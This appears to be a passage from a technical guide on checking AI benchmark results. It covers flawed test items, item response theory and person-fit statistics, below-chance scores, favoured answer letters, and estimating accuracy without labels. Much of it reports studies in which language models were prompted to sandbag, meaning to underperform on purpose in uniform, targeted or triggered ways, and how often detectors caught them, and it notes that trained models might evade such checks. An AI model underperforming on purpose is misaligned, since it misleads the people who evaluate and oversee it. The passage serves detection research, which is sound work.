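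FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them hidden. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on June 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338. Secrecy probably made the errors harder to find, because outside mathematicians could check only the few public problems. OpenAI funded the set and has exclusive access to part of it, so the problems were not hidden from everyone.

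The correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts. When errors lower all scores in a regular way, the line fitted across models absorbs most of the effect. But some errors hit one model much harder than others. Anthropic corrected faults in the airline section of τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service, and retested three of its models:

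| Model | Original version | Corrected version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | +17.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | +7.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | +14.9 points |

On the original version of the test, Opus 4.5 seemed no better than Sonnet 4.5. It scored low partly because it found legitimate ways around the airline's rules to help customers when the grading required a refusal. Anthropic wrote the corrections and had an interest in the result, so an independent check would be valuable. Still, an evaluator who expected Opus 4.5 to do better than the smaller model would have recorded a shortfall caused by the test.

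To avoid this, reviewers should check the hidden items before they see the suspect model's answers, and include a random sample of items that other models passed. If they correct any items, the evaluator must rescore all the models and refit the line, since rescoring only the suspect model would give it an advantage over the models that define its expected score.

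## Can the pattern of right and wrong answers reveal lost or withheld ability?

The pattern can reveal an uneven loss of ability, but usually not a loss that makes the model weaker at everything. Most models that score 58% on the private biology test get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. If a model instead scores 58% by missing many easy questions and getting many hard ones right, it may have a fault or be underperforming deliberately.

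### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational and psychological testing. It describes the chance that a particular test-taker answers a particular item correctly. The two-parameter version is:

P(correct) = logistic(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same curve, applied here to single items with discrimination as the slope. A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly if a is 1, and an 88% chance if a is 2.

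A computer estimates all these numbers together from a table of many models' right and wrong answers. The evaluator can then hold the item values fixed and estimate a new model's ability from its answers alone. Items with high discrimination count more, so two models with the same percentage score can get different ability estimates.

Estimating the item values takes many test-takers. Human tests often have thousands, but an evaluator of language models may have a few dozen. With so few, some item will happen to separate the stronger models from the weaker ones perfectly, and its estimated discrimination will grow without limit. To measure how unstable the estimates can be, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and re-estimated those items in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the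 items kept only 28% of their discrimination. They kept 68% after the researchers added prior assumptions that pull extreme values towards normal ones. An evaluator who has run the private biology test on ten other models therefore has only a rough idea of how hard each question is.

### Measuring how odd a pattern is

A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a test-taker's answers are, given its estimated ability. The most common one, l_z, starts from the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability of the whole pattern. For each item, the evaluator takes ln P if the answer was right and ln(1 − P) if it was wrong, and adds them up. The statistic is then:

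l_z = (log-likelihood − its expected value) / its standard deviation

The expected value is the sum of P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P) over all items. The variance is the sum of P(1 − P) × [ln(P / (1 − P))]². A value near zero is typical, and a strongly negative value means the test-taker failed easy items, passed hard ones, or both.

Suppose a model with an ability of 0 takes a test of five items, all with a discrimination of 1:

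| Item | Difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Contribution if right | Contribution if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.94 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −3.00 |
| 2 | −2.20 | 0.90 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 3 | −0.85 | 0.70 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.30 | −1.20 | −0.36 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 0.10 | −2.30 | −0.11 |

The expected log-likelihood is about −2.1, with a standard deviation of 1.26. Two models could each get three of the five items right and have very different l_z values. If the first passes the three easiest items, its log-likelihood is about −1.0, so its l_z is (−1.0 + 2.1) / 1.26, or about 0.9. If the second fails the two easiest items and passes the other three, its log-likelihood is about −9.2 and its l_z is about −5.6.

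Five items are far too few for a real test. No pattern on these five can have an l_z above 0.9, so the values can't follow a normal curve. A value of −5.6 or lower would occur about once in 100 million tests if they did, but a sound model would produce a pattern at least that improbable on these items about once in 4,000.

On longer tests, estimating a model's ability as the value that best fits its answers makes those answers look less surprising than they should. The usual cut-offs from the normal curve then flag fewer models than intended. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) re-examines the statistician Snijders's correction for this. An evaluator with enough sound models can avoid the problem by calculating l_z for each of them and setting the cut-off from those values.

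### Which losses leave a trace

The biology model scored 58% when the prediction was 67%. Suppose that 100 of the 200 questions are easy, with a 95% chance of a right answer for a sound model of this ability, and the other 100 are hard, with a 39% chance. Here are two ways to lose nine points, again with a discrimination of 1 for every question:

| Model | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Score | Average l_z |
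|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 95 | 39 | 67% | about 0 |
| Weaker at everything | 91 | 25 | 58% | about 0 |
| Sound, but a fault spoils 13% of its answers at random | 82 | 34 | 58% | about −3.6 |

Compression that makes a model slightly worse at everything could produce the middle row. The model's answers would look like those of an undamaged but less able model. A server that sometimes returns garbled text could produce the bottom row, because it spoils answers to easy questions as readily as answers to hard ones. The evaluator would see the model fail more easy questions than its success on hard ones would suggest.

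In this idealised case, the pattern of answers can reveal a much smaller loss than the score can. A nine-point loss of this kind would usually show in l_z, whereas a comparison with the predicted score is reliable only for losses of about 19 points or more. This advantage depends on sound models following the curves closely, which real models often don't do.

A model that deliberately failed all 27 questions about dangerous pathogens could produce the same bottom row and the same l_z if those questions had the usual mix of easy and hard, so the evaluator has to look at which questions the model failed. Errors in the answer key are easier to rule out. If the key is wrong for 27 questions, other models fail them too, which raises their estimated difficulty and makes another failure on them unsurprising.

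### A trial with 192 language models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, applied these methods to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They collected answers from 192 chat models, ranging from small open models to commercial ones such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

To test for sandbagging, the researchers used 196 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They built model organisms by adding a system prompt that told a model it was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs, this instruction applied to every item (uniform sandbagging). In others, it applied only to the category of harm where the model was weakest (targeted), or only when a particular phrase appeared (triggered). The prompt came in a plain version, one that gave the model a persona, and one that offered it an incentive.

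The researchers calculated l_z for 171 models without these prompts and set the cut-off at the lowest tenth, which was −0.87. This fixed the false-positive rate at 10%, or about 17 of the 171 models. On a standard normal curve, the cut-off would have been −1.28.

| Type of sandbagging | Runs that person-fit flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 28 of 31 | 90% |
| Triggered | 29 of 30 | 97% |
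| Uniform | 11 of 31 | 35% |

Because there were few runs, the true rate for uniform sandbagging could be anywhere from about 21% to 53%, even if the runs were independent. The rate also varied with the prompt, from 2 of 11 runs with the plain version to 7 of 10 with the incentive. Even so, the gap between uniform and selective sandbagging is too large to be chance. With a random 100 of the 196 items, person-fit still flagged all 11 targeted runs under the plain prompt, but only one of the 11 uniform runs.

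These results come from a benchmark of safety behaviour, not capability. It counted a refusal as the right answer, so a model that "sandbagged" by hiding its willingness to help with harmful requests scored higher than usual. A model hiding its knowledge of biology would have to give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. It might do this clumsily and leave a more unusual pattern of answers, or it might miss the hardest questions first and look exactly like a weaker model. The trial can't show which is more likely. The researchers also note that they used prompts to induce sandbagging, and that a model trained to underperform or evade these checks may be harder to catch.

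They also found that about ten questions, chosen one at a time to suit the model's estimated ability, were enough to estimate its score on several of the benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the full cost. Such a short test would be useless for person-fit, which needs easy questions to show whether the model fails them. The short test favors questions the model has an even chance of passing, because those are the most informative for estimating ability. At P = 0.5, a right answer is exactly as probable as a wrong one, so neither result is unexpected.

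### Tests that need an older record

To detect uniform sandbagging, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each model's ability from 40 items and compared the result with an earlier estimate. They flagged a run if the difference was larger than 40 items could produce by chance. This ability-shift test caught 84% of the uniform runs, including every run under the plain and persona prompts that person-fit had missed. Together, the two tests caught 94% to 97% of each type of sandbagging.

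An evaluator without a historical baseline could compare the model's estimated ability with a predicted ability instead of an earlier estimate. Uniform sandbagging moved the ability estimate by a median of 1.69 units. On an item with a discrimination of 1, that would raise a model's refusal rate from 50% to 84%, a change large enough to stand out even against a rough prediction. The selective runs moved the estimate by only 0.24 to 0.35 units, too small a shift to be likely to stand out.

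The response-fingerprint test checks how often a model's new answers agree with the claimed model's earlier answers to the same items, so the evaluator needs those earlier answers and not just an old ability estimate. The researchers tried this on 16 hosted models with 500 items each. They correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models and declined to separate two catalogue entries that seemed to be the same model under different names. Fingerprints can also distinguish models of similar ability. Of 8,911 pairs of models, 41 were too close in ability for a 40-item test on any of the benchmarks to tell apart, but the models in each of those pairs disagreed on at least 284 items.

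Even an unchanged service doesn't repeat its answers exactly. On one benchmark, where a classifier graded the answers, the typical service's grades changed between runs on 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, where a similarity score decided whether an answer was true, they changed on 25%, because small differences in wording pushed answers across the pass mark. One service's TruthfulQA grades differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items. The researchers concluded that the model had changed, since resampling would have explained only 2.0%. But 33.6% is much closer to the typical 25%, so the conclusion depends on whether 2.0% is the right comparison for that service. Other checks on hosted models need a trusted running copy instead of saved answers.

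### Scores below chance

A score far below chance on a multiple-choice test suggests that a model recognises the right answers and avoids them. An evaluator can check for this without answers from any other model.

Suppose a model gets 12 out of 100 four-option questions right. If it were guessing, the number of right answers would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 4.3. The chance of getting 12 or fewer right would be about 1 in 1,000. An evaluator who accepts a 5% false-positive rate would raise an alarm at 17 or fewer.

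According to *Below-Chance Blindness*, this idea comes from clinical tests for feigned impairment, which mostly offer only two answers per question. The argument is clearest in that format. Someone who scores well below chance on such a test is almost certainly avoiding the right answers. But few people who feign impairment score that low, so clinicians combine several tests and also use cut-offs above chance.

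The same weakness applies to AI systems. If a model avoids every answer it knows and guesses the rest, it must know about half the answers to score 12%. A model that holds back only some of what it knows can easily score above 25%.

*Below-Chance Blindness*, by Jon-Paul Cacioli, tested the method on three small models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Cacioli told the models to underperform deliberately and act like a much weaker model. Each then answered 500 questions in each of four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, where guessing gives 10%. No model scored significantly below chance in any subject. The lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama on law. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction.

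When the models were instead told to choose the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's score in economics fell to 2.4% and Phi's to 3.0%. These two models could evidently identify and avoid right answers, but the instruction to "underperform" had not made them do so. Llama's score stayed above 10% even with the new instruction. A score above chance is therefore weak evidence that a model is performing at full ability.

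### Favourite answer positions

When Cacioli told Llama to do badly, its accuracy fell because it chose certain answer letters more often. It picked E for 31.8% of questions and F for 26.1%. But its accuracy rose by 32.7 points on physics questions whose right answer was E.

The options in that study always appeared in the same order, so the models might have chosen the wrong answers at E and F for their content rather than their position. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, repeated the test on 2,000 questions with the options rotated. When told to underperform, Llama chose E 51.2% of the time with the original order and 49.9% with the rotated one. Its accuracy on the rotated questions was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. When the models answered honestly, rotating the options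 changed no model's accuracy by more than a percentage point.

An evaluator can summarise how evenly a model uses the letters with normalised entropy:

entropy = −Σ q ln q / ln(number of options)

Here q is the share of answers that went to each letter. The result is 1 if the model uses all the letters equally and 0 if it always picks the same one. Llama's entropy was 0.97 when it answered honestly and 0.68 when it was underperforming. This check needs no earlier score, because the evaluator knows how often each letter is correct and can compare the model's choices with those frequencies.

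The evidence for such a check is still thin. Only one of the three models complied with the instruction. The main analysis, which Cacioli had specified in advance, tested whether Llama gave the same letter to the same question after rotation. It did so for 37.3% of questions, below the 50% needed to confirm a fixed preference for positions. Llama's preference was stable overall but varied on individual questions. Phi favoured J in the earlier study but not in this one. Nobody has measured how often the check would flag a sound model, and other kinds of stressful prompt might also make a model choose letters less evenly.

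A model can also favor one letter and still respond to the content of the questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, gave two Llama models six instructions to do badly. With the standard instruction to underperform, one model put about half of its answers on E and the other put nearly two thirds on G, yet both still did better on easier questions. A vaguer instruction lowered accuracy by about 8 points while the letters stayed almost even, so an entropy check would have missed the underperformance. The most elaborate instruction was to work out the right answer and then choose another. Given that instruction, Llama-3-8B chose I for 99.9% of questions, the same letter it chose when it saw no question. Its score of 9.9% would look like honest guessing to an evaluator who didn't count the letters.

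These were small models following open instructions, and a more capable model may not need such a shortcut. Cacioli suggests that the check could become less useful as models grow more sophisticated. A model that chose plausible wrong answers in every position would pass it. Evaluators can still run it with very little extra work, since they already have the answer letters.

### Innocent causes of odd patterns

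Models that are working normally often get easy questions wrong and hard ones right. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on 1,100 medical exam questions in 11 topics and grouped the questions by difficulty. None of the models had been told to underperform, yet 35 of them scored higher on some group than on the next easier one. In 23 of those cases the difference was under three points and may have been chance, but others were large. OpenAI's Codex Mini, third in the overall ranking, got 88.5% of the easiest group right and 98.1% of the next. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B scored 19.8 points higher on the hardest group than on the second hardest.

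A model's ability can vary by topic because its training was uneven. GPT-5 was the best model in eight of the 11 topics, but Kimi K2, a mid-ranked model, beat it in communication skills by almost one standard deviation. Kimi K2 was much weaker on the lungs and kidneys. On a test that mixed these topics, its failures on easy kidney questions could look like targeted sandbagging. Luo and colleagues therefore estimated a separate ability for each topic. They also dropped questions that didn't seem to measure the same ability as the rest of their topic, which left 645 of the 1,100 questions.

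Guessing can produce odd patterns too. According to the two-parameter model, a weak test-taker has almost no chance on a very hard item, but with four options it will be right a quarter of the time. Among weak models in the medical study, the patterns that person-fit flagged were mostly those with three or more right answers to questions that fewer than a fifth of all models could answer. A three-parameter model allows for guessing by adding a minimum chance c:

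P(correct) = c + (1 − c) × logistic(a(θ − b))

If c is 0.25, a 0.1 chance of a right answer in the two-parameter model becomes 0.325, so a right answer is no longer surprising. Models write their answers freely on the eight safety benchmarks, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adding c improved the fit on only one of them. Adding c would probably matter much more on a multiple-choice biology test.

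A habit of giving one particular answer can look even more like deliberate avoidance. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions. On one yes-or-no task, BgGPT correctly answered all 122 questions whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Hebrew-Gemma did exactly the reverse. An evaluator who used only the "No" questions would have seen BgGPT score 0 out of 128, where guessing would average 64, and might have taken this as proof of sandbagging. It is more likely that the model nearly always said "Yes". A test for below-chance scores therefore needs correct answers spread evenly across the options.

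Even without such habits, two sound models with the same score can differ on a large share of questions. Two models in this study differed by only 14 right answers in total, yet on 2,158 questions one of them was right and the other wrong. To describe such differences, the researchers placed every model and every question on a map and used this formula:

P(correct) = logistic(model's overall level + question's easiness − distance between them)

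When models and questions are placed in a shared space, a model does better on questions that lie close to it. Adding the distances improved predictions of held-out answers, even after the researchers had allowed for each model's strengths by task and by correct answer. A single ability score is therefore too simple a description of a model, and some of the answer patterns that person-fit statistics flag are ordinary differences between models.

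A richer formula can still miss sandbagging. If a model deliberately fails pathogen questions, the computer can place it far from those questions on the map, where its answers fit the formula well. The deliberate failure would then look like one more specialisation. It is better to compare the model with others that have similar training, such as those from the same developer. If they all do badly on pathogens, the developer probably left the subject out of the training data or trained all of them to avoid it. If only the model being tested does badly, it needs a closer look.

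The way a harness scores answers also matters. Some harnesses compare the probabilities a model gives to the letters A to D, and others compare the probabilities of the full text of each option. In a separate experiment with 18 models in the same study, scoring by letter made a model's successes depend more on which letter was right. An evaluator who takes item difficulties from one kind of harness and the suspect model's answers from the other may find a strange pattern caused only by the mismatch.

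### After a pattern has raised an alarm

When l_z is low, the evaluator knows which questions to examine. For the biology model, these are the easy ones it failed, and asking them again takes little effort. If a fault spoils answers at random, the model will pass most of them the second time and fail others. If it fails the same ones again, the evaluator can check what they have in common. Failures only on long questions suggest that the service is cutting off text, and failures that disappear when the answer options are reordered suggest that the model is biased toward certain letters.

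If the failures are all about one subject and persist when the questions are reworded, the model either lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Its answers look the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to modify the model or its instructions and see whether the missing ability comes back.

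## Can performance be estimated when no correct answers are available?

Performance can be estimated roughly if the evaluator has marked answers from a similar setting and knows how the new inputs differ. The hospital whose triage assistant began to receive Spanish messages is in this position. Suppose the assistant assigns each message an urgency level, and doctors have marked its answers to 1,000 English messages and found 80% correct, but nobody has marked its answers to the Spanish ones.

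A label is the correct answer for an input. Most estimation methods need a labelled reference sample, which here is the English messages, as well as the unlabelled new inputs and the model's outputs on both. The hospital therefore needs some labels, but not past results in Spanish. The methods give it an estimate to use in place of the observed score, and it still has to compare that estimate with an expected score.

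### From the model's confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that these probabilities match how often it is right, its average confidence on new inputs equals its accuracy on those inputs.

Most models are not that well calibrated. Suppose the assistant's average confidence is 90% on the English messages, where its accuracy is 80%, and 84% on the Spanish ones. If the hospital used the 84% as its estimate of Spanish accuracy, it would conclude that the assistant does better in Spanish, even though its confidence is lower there. The hospital could instead subtract the six-point fall in confidence from the English accuracy and get 74%, but this estimate is right only if the assistant is overconfident by the same amount in both languages.

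Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, which counts cases instead of averaging probabilities. The assistant got 20% of the English messages wrong, so the hospital sets a confidence threshold that 20% of those messages fall below, say 0.75. If 31% of the Spanish messages fall below the same threshold, the assistant's predicted accuracy on them is 69%.

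The 200 English messages below the threshold may not be the same 200 that the assistant got wrong. For example, 120 of them might be wrong and 80 right, with another 80 wrong answers above the threshold. The two groups of 80 cancel out, so the count is still correct, but they may not cancel out in Spanish. If the assistant confidently misreads a common Spanish idiom, wrong answers above the threshold will outnumber right answers below it, and the accuracy estimate will be too high.

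### From reweighted labels

Importance weighting makes the labelled sample resemble the new inputs. Suppose 80% of the English messages concern adults and 20% concern children, and the assistant is right on 85% of the messages about adults and 60% of those about children. If half of the Spanish messages concern children, the hospital counts each English message about a child 2.5 times and each message about an adult 0.625 times. The estimated accuracy falls from 80% to 72.5%.

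This assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs has changed but the chance that each answer is correct for a given input has not. The reference sample must also contain every kind of case found in the new data. The English sample contains no Spanish, so the hospital can correct for the patients' ages but not for their language.

### From agreement between models

An evaluator can also train a second model on the same data from a different random starting point and count how often the two disagree on the new inputs. If they disagree on 25%, the estimated accuracy is 75%. This works when the disagreement rate is close to a single model's error rate, and it fails when the models make the same mistakes.

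Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

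Suppose two models each miss 30 out of 100 questions. They miss 25 of the same questions, and give the same wrong answer to 15 of those. They therefore disagree on only 20 questions, so the accuracy estimated from their disagreement is 80%, although each model is right on 70%.

With more models, an evaluator can correct for some of this. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) plots how often pairs of models agree on new data against how often they agree on familiar data. For language models fine-tuned to answer questions, the points lay close to a line with nearly the same slope and intercept as the line relating accuracy on the two kinds of data. An evaluator can therefore fit the agreement line without labels for the new data, then use it to convert a model's accuracy on familiar data into an estimate for the new data. This works like the line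 between public and hidden scores, except that nobody has to mark the hidden tasks. The evaluator needs a group of models and must assume that the two lines match on this data too.

### How large the errors are

Garg and colleagues compared these methods on image and text classifiers. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after they recalibrated each model on its reference sample. Their version of importance weighting grouped cases by the model's confidence.

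| New data | Average confidence | Importance weighting | Agreement of two models | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 10.8 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Living things, same subgroups | 10.5 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate method in every row, but its error nearly tripled when the new images showed subgroups missing from the training data, as if a model had learned the category "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others. If the errors follow a normal curve, an evaluator could reliably detect a loss of 2.5 points when the average error is 0.8 points, but the loss would have to be about 35 points when the average error is 11.4. Both figures leave out other sources of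 error. The hospital can't tell from unlabelled messages which row its Spanish patients resemble.

Some methods produce a score that correlates with accuracy rather than an estimate of accuracy. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat et al., 2024) measures how much one step of further training would change a model's last layer. The training labels are the model's own answers where it is confident and random labels elsewhere. A larger change indicates lower accuracy. An evaluator with access to the model's weights can use the score to rank several sets of inputs, but would need some labelled sets to convert it into a percentage.

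### Why no method can always work

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy correctly for every kind of change. The labelled reference sample and the new inputs don't determine the correct answers to the new inputs, so several accuracies fit the same data unless the evaluator adds an assumption that determines those answers.

To see this, suppose a simple version of the triage assistant marks a message as urgent if it mentions a fever and as not urgent otherwise. In the reference sample, 600 out of 1,000 messages mention a fever. In a new batch, 840 out of 1,000 do. Here are two possible reasons:

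| Messages | Reference sample | More people with a fever write in | More patients are urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, urgent | 450 | 630 | 810 |
| Fever, not urgent | 150 | 210 | 30 |
| No fever, urgent | 50 | 20 | 90 |
| No fever, not urgent | 350 | 140 | 70 |
| Assistant's accuracy | 80% | 77% | 88% |

The hospital may have started advising people with a fever to use the assistant. This is covariate shift, because 75% of patients who mention a fever are still urgent. Or there may be label shift, where a dangerous disease has raised the share of urgent patients from 50% to 90%, but urgent patients still mention a fever 90% of the time and other patients 30% of the time. In both cases, the assistant receives 840 messages that mention a fever and 160 that don't, and it marks 840 as urgent with the same confidence. But its accuracy falls by three percentage points under the covariate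 shift and rises by eight under the label shift.

The possible range is even wider if the meaning of the labels can change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, note that the correct answers can change arbitrarily while the inputs look exactly the same as before. They propose a weaker assumption than covariate or label shift alone. The labels and a few features may change together, as when customer losses rise in some states and fall in others, but the other features must keep their old relationship to the labels and those few features. Estimating performance under this assumption reduced the error on real datasets by up to 66% compared with standard approaches, though the evaluator still has to assume that only a few features changed.

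Garg and colleagues kept each model fixed and changed only its inputs. A fault in the model may change how its confidence relates to its accuracy, which would make an old threshold misleading. The hospital should therefore run the English messages through the current service again before it sets the threshold. A model that sandbagged only in Spanish could still go undetected, because it could give its wrong answers with high confidence.

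### Adding an outside model

If a model is confidently wrong about new inputs, its own outputs may not reveal the errors. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces FRAP, a method that adds a foundation model, which is a general model trained on very broad data. FRAP uses CLIP or SigLIP, which score how well an image matches a written description.

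FRAP first rescales the outside model's scores so that its probabilities are, overall, as close as possible to those of the model under test. It then blends the two sets of probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model. Suppose the tested model gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while CLIP gives "cat" 0.3 and "dog" 0.7. The weights are 0.9/1.6 and 0.7/1.6, and the blend gives "cat" 0.64 and "dog" 0.36. FRAP multiplies the tested model's probabilities by the blended ones and adds the results to get a score of 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.61. If CLIP had given "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, the score would have been 0.75. FRAP then uses labelled data to set a threshold for the score, as in thresholded confidence, and counts the new images whose scores fall below it.

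Across 18 sets of images, FRAP with CLIP had the lowest average error, at 6.53 points, and was the best method on 6 of the sets. The next-best method averaged 6.72 points, and thresholded confidence about 8.5. FRAP's error varied widely between sets. On natural variants of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was 2.1 points, compared with 12 or more for thresholded confidence. On handwritten digits it was 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for plain average confidence.

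Li and colleagues also replaced CLIP with random probabilities, and the average error rose only to 8.10 points. They present this as a sign of robustness, but it also suggests that CLIP's knowledge contributes only about 1.6 points of accuracy. They tested only image classification and leave language to future work.

### Separating new cases from faulty data

A change in the recorded inputs may come from the people using a system or from a fault in the recording software. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a database error has filled in zeros for people who listen as much as ever.

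They simulated both causes and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are right and the share of departures it catches, on a scale from 0 to 1. Importance weighting treats the change as a change in the people. Optimal transport, the other method they tried, matches new records to old ones and gives them the old labels, which is reasonable if a fault has altered the records but the people are the same. The table gives the average errors.

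| What changed | Assuming the old score still holds | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the activity records became zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate for the cause it assumes, but worse than doing nothing for the other cause or when both causes were present.

Counterfactual model testing reproduces data faults and population changes separately on labelled reference data. Suppose the software's logs show that age is missing from 60% of new records. The evaluator deletes age from 60% of the reference records and fills the gaps as the live system does. The evaluator then reweights the records to match the new population, using only features unaffected by the fault, such as country. To estimate current performance, the evaluator runs the model on the altered records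 and checks its answers against the labels. Repeating the test with one fault undone estimates how much repairing that fault should improve performance.

Leest and colleagues tested the combined method on 15 real tabular datasets with simulated faults. When data were missing in the music-service example, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting, 6.3 for optimal transport and 13.5 for assuming that nothing had changed. Across the 12 datasets taken from an existing benchmark, the average error was 1.7 points for the combined method, 2.6 for importance weighting, 5.8 for optimal transport and 3.4 for assuming no change. The combined method usually did best, though not on every dataset and measure.

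These figures come from favourable conditions, because the researchers gave the method information about every fault they had introduced. When they withheld this information for some faults, the errors grew. In a 12-week simulation of the music service, the method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The fall occurred even without the simulated faults, and coincided with a near doubling of the share of subscribers who left. The researchers did not establish the cause. If the relationship between listening and leaving changed, the method would not detect it, as the impossibility result implies.

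### Answers written in free form

A triage assistant chooses from a fixed list, but most language models write out their answers. Each token has its own probability and the same answer can be worded in many ways, so no single number represents the model's confidence in its answer.

In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) measured how evenly a model spread its probability over the 20 most likely tokens at each step. They summarised these measurements for each answer with ten statistics, such as the average and the maximum, and trained a classifier on two labelled benchmarks to predict from them whether an answer was right. They then estimated the model's accuracy on an unlabelled benchmark by averaging the classifier's predictions.

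The tests covered nine open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten mathematics and science benchmarks. When one labelled benchmark was easy and the other very hard, the average error ranged from 3 points for Phi-3.5-mini to 15 for GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model. With two benchmarks of medium difficulty, it ranged from 9 to 19 points. The older thresholding method, applied to the maximum in each answer, did better overall, with a median error of 8 points against 13. With an average error of 8 points, only losses of about 25 points or more would be reliably detectable.

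The same researchers also tried to predict the scores that another language model, acting as a judge, gave to ordinary conversations. The predictions followed the judge's scores closely for only four of the nine models. The method did not always work on conversations when it worked on the mathematics and science questions, so an evaluator has to check it on each model and kind of task.

Other studies have produced conflicting results about which signal is reliable. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found that the average log-probability of a model's tokens was more reliable on unfamiliar questions than trained predictors were, because the predictors had learned which questions were easy in the training set. But in Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's tests, thresholds based on that average were among the least accurate. For GPT-OSS on two mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers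 even tended to have a higher average than right ones.

Agreement among several answers from one model may carry over to a new language better than token probabilities do. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.08 for agreement when the language of mathematics problems changed, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. This result is encouraging for the hospital, but a model that repeats the same mistake in every answer would still look reliable.

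Thresholds can also fail completely when transferred between similar tasks. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sought a confidence threshold above which answers met a reliability target. A threshold set on NQ Open, a collection of general-knowledge questions, certified no answers on TriviaQA, another such collection, even after labelled examples from TriviaQA were added.

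When no correct answers are available, many companies use a language model to judge the outputs. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. They overstated accuracy more for models from their own provider. Judges also understate the accuracy of stronger models. A judge therefore needs to be checked against some human labels before it can replace human marking.

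The studies of free-form answers mainly cover small open models and questions with checkable answers. None tests a frontier model on long tasks with tools, or a model that underperforms on purpose.

For written answers, marking a small sample may be more useful than any of these estimates. If the true Spanish accuracy is about 69%, marking 21 randomly chosen messages gives a standard error of 10 points, which is about as uncertain as an estimate with an average error of 8 points. Matching an average error of 2 points would take about 340 messages. A hospital that can have 100 Spanish messages marked should do that first. Estimates without labels are more useful when correct answers arrive late, as in the music-service example (37 days), or when an evaluator has to watch hundreds of groups of users and decide whose answers to mark first.

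## How can a hosted model be checked from the first day of use?

If a model's weights are public, an evaluator can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the hosted service's on the first day. The service should do as well as the copy, so the evaluator needs no earlier score. If the weights are secret, the evaluator can usually only start keeping a record on the first day and watch for later changes.

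### Why one model name can mean different services

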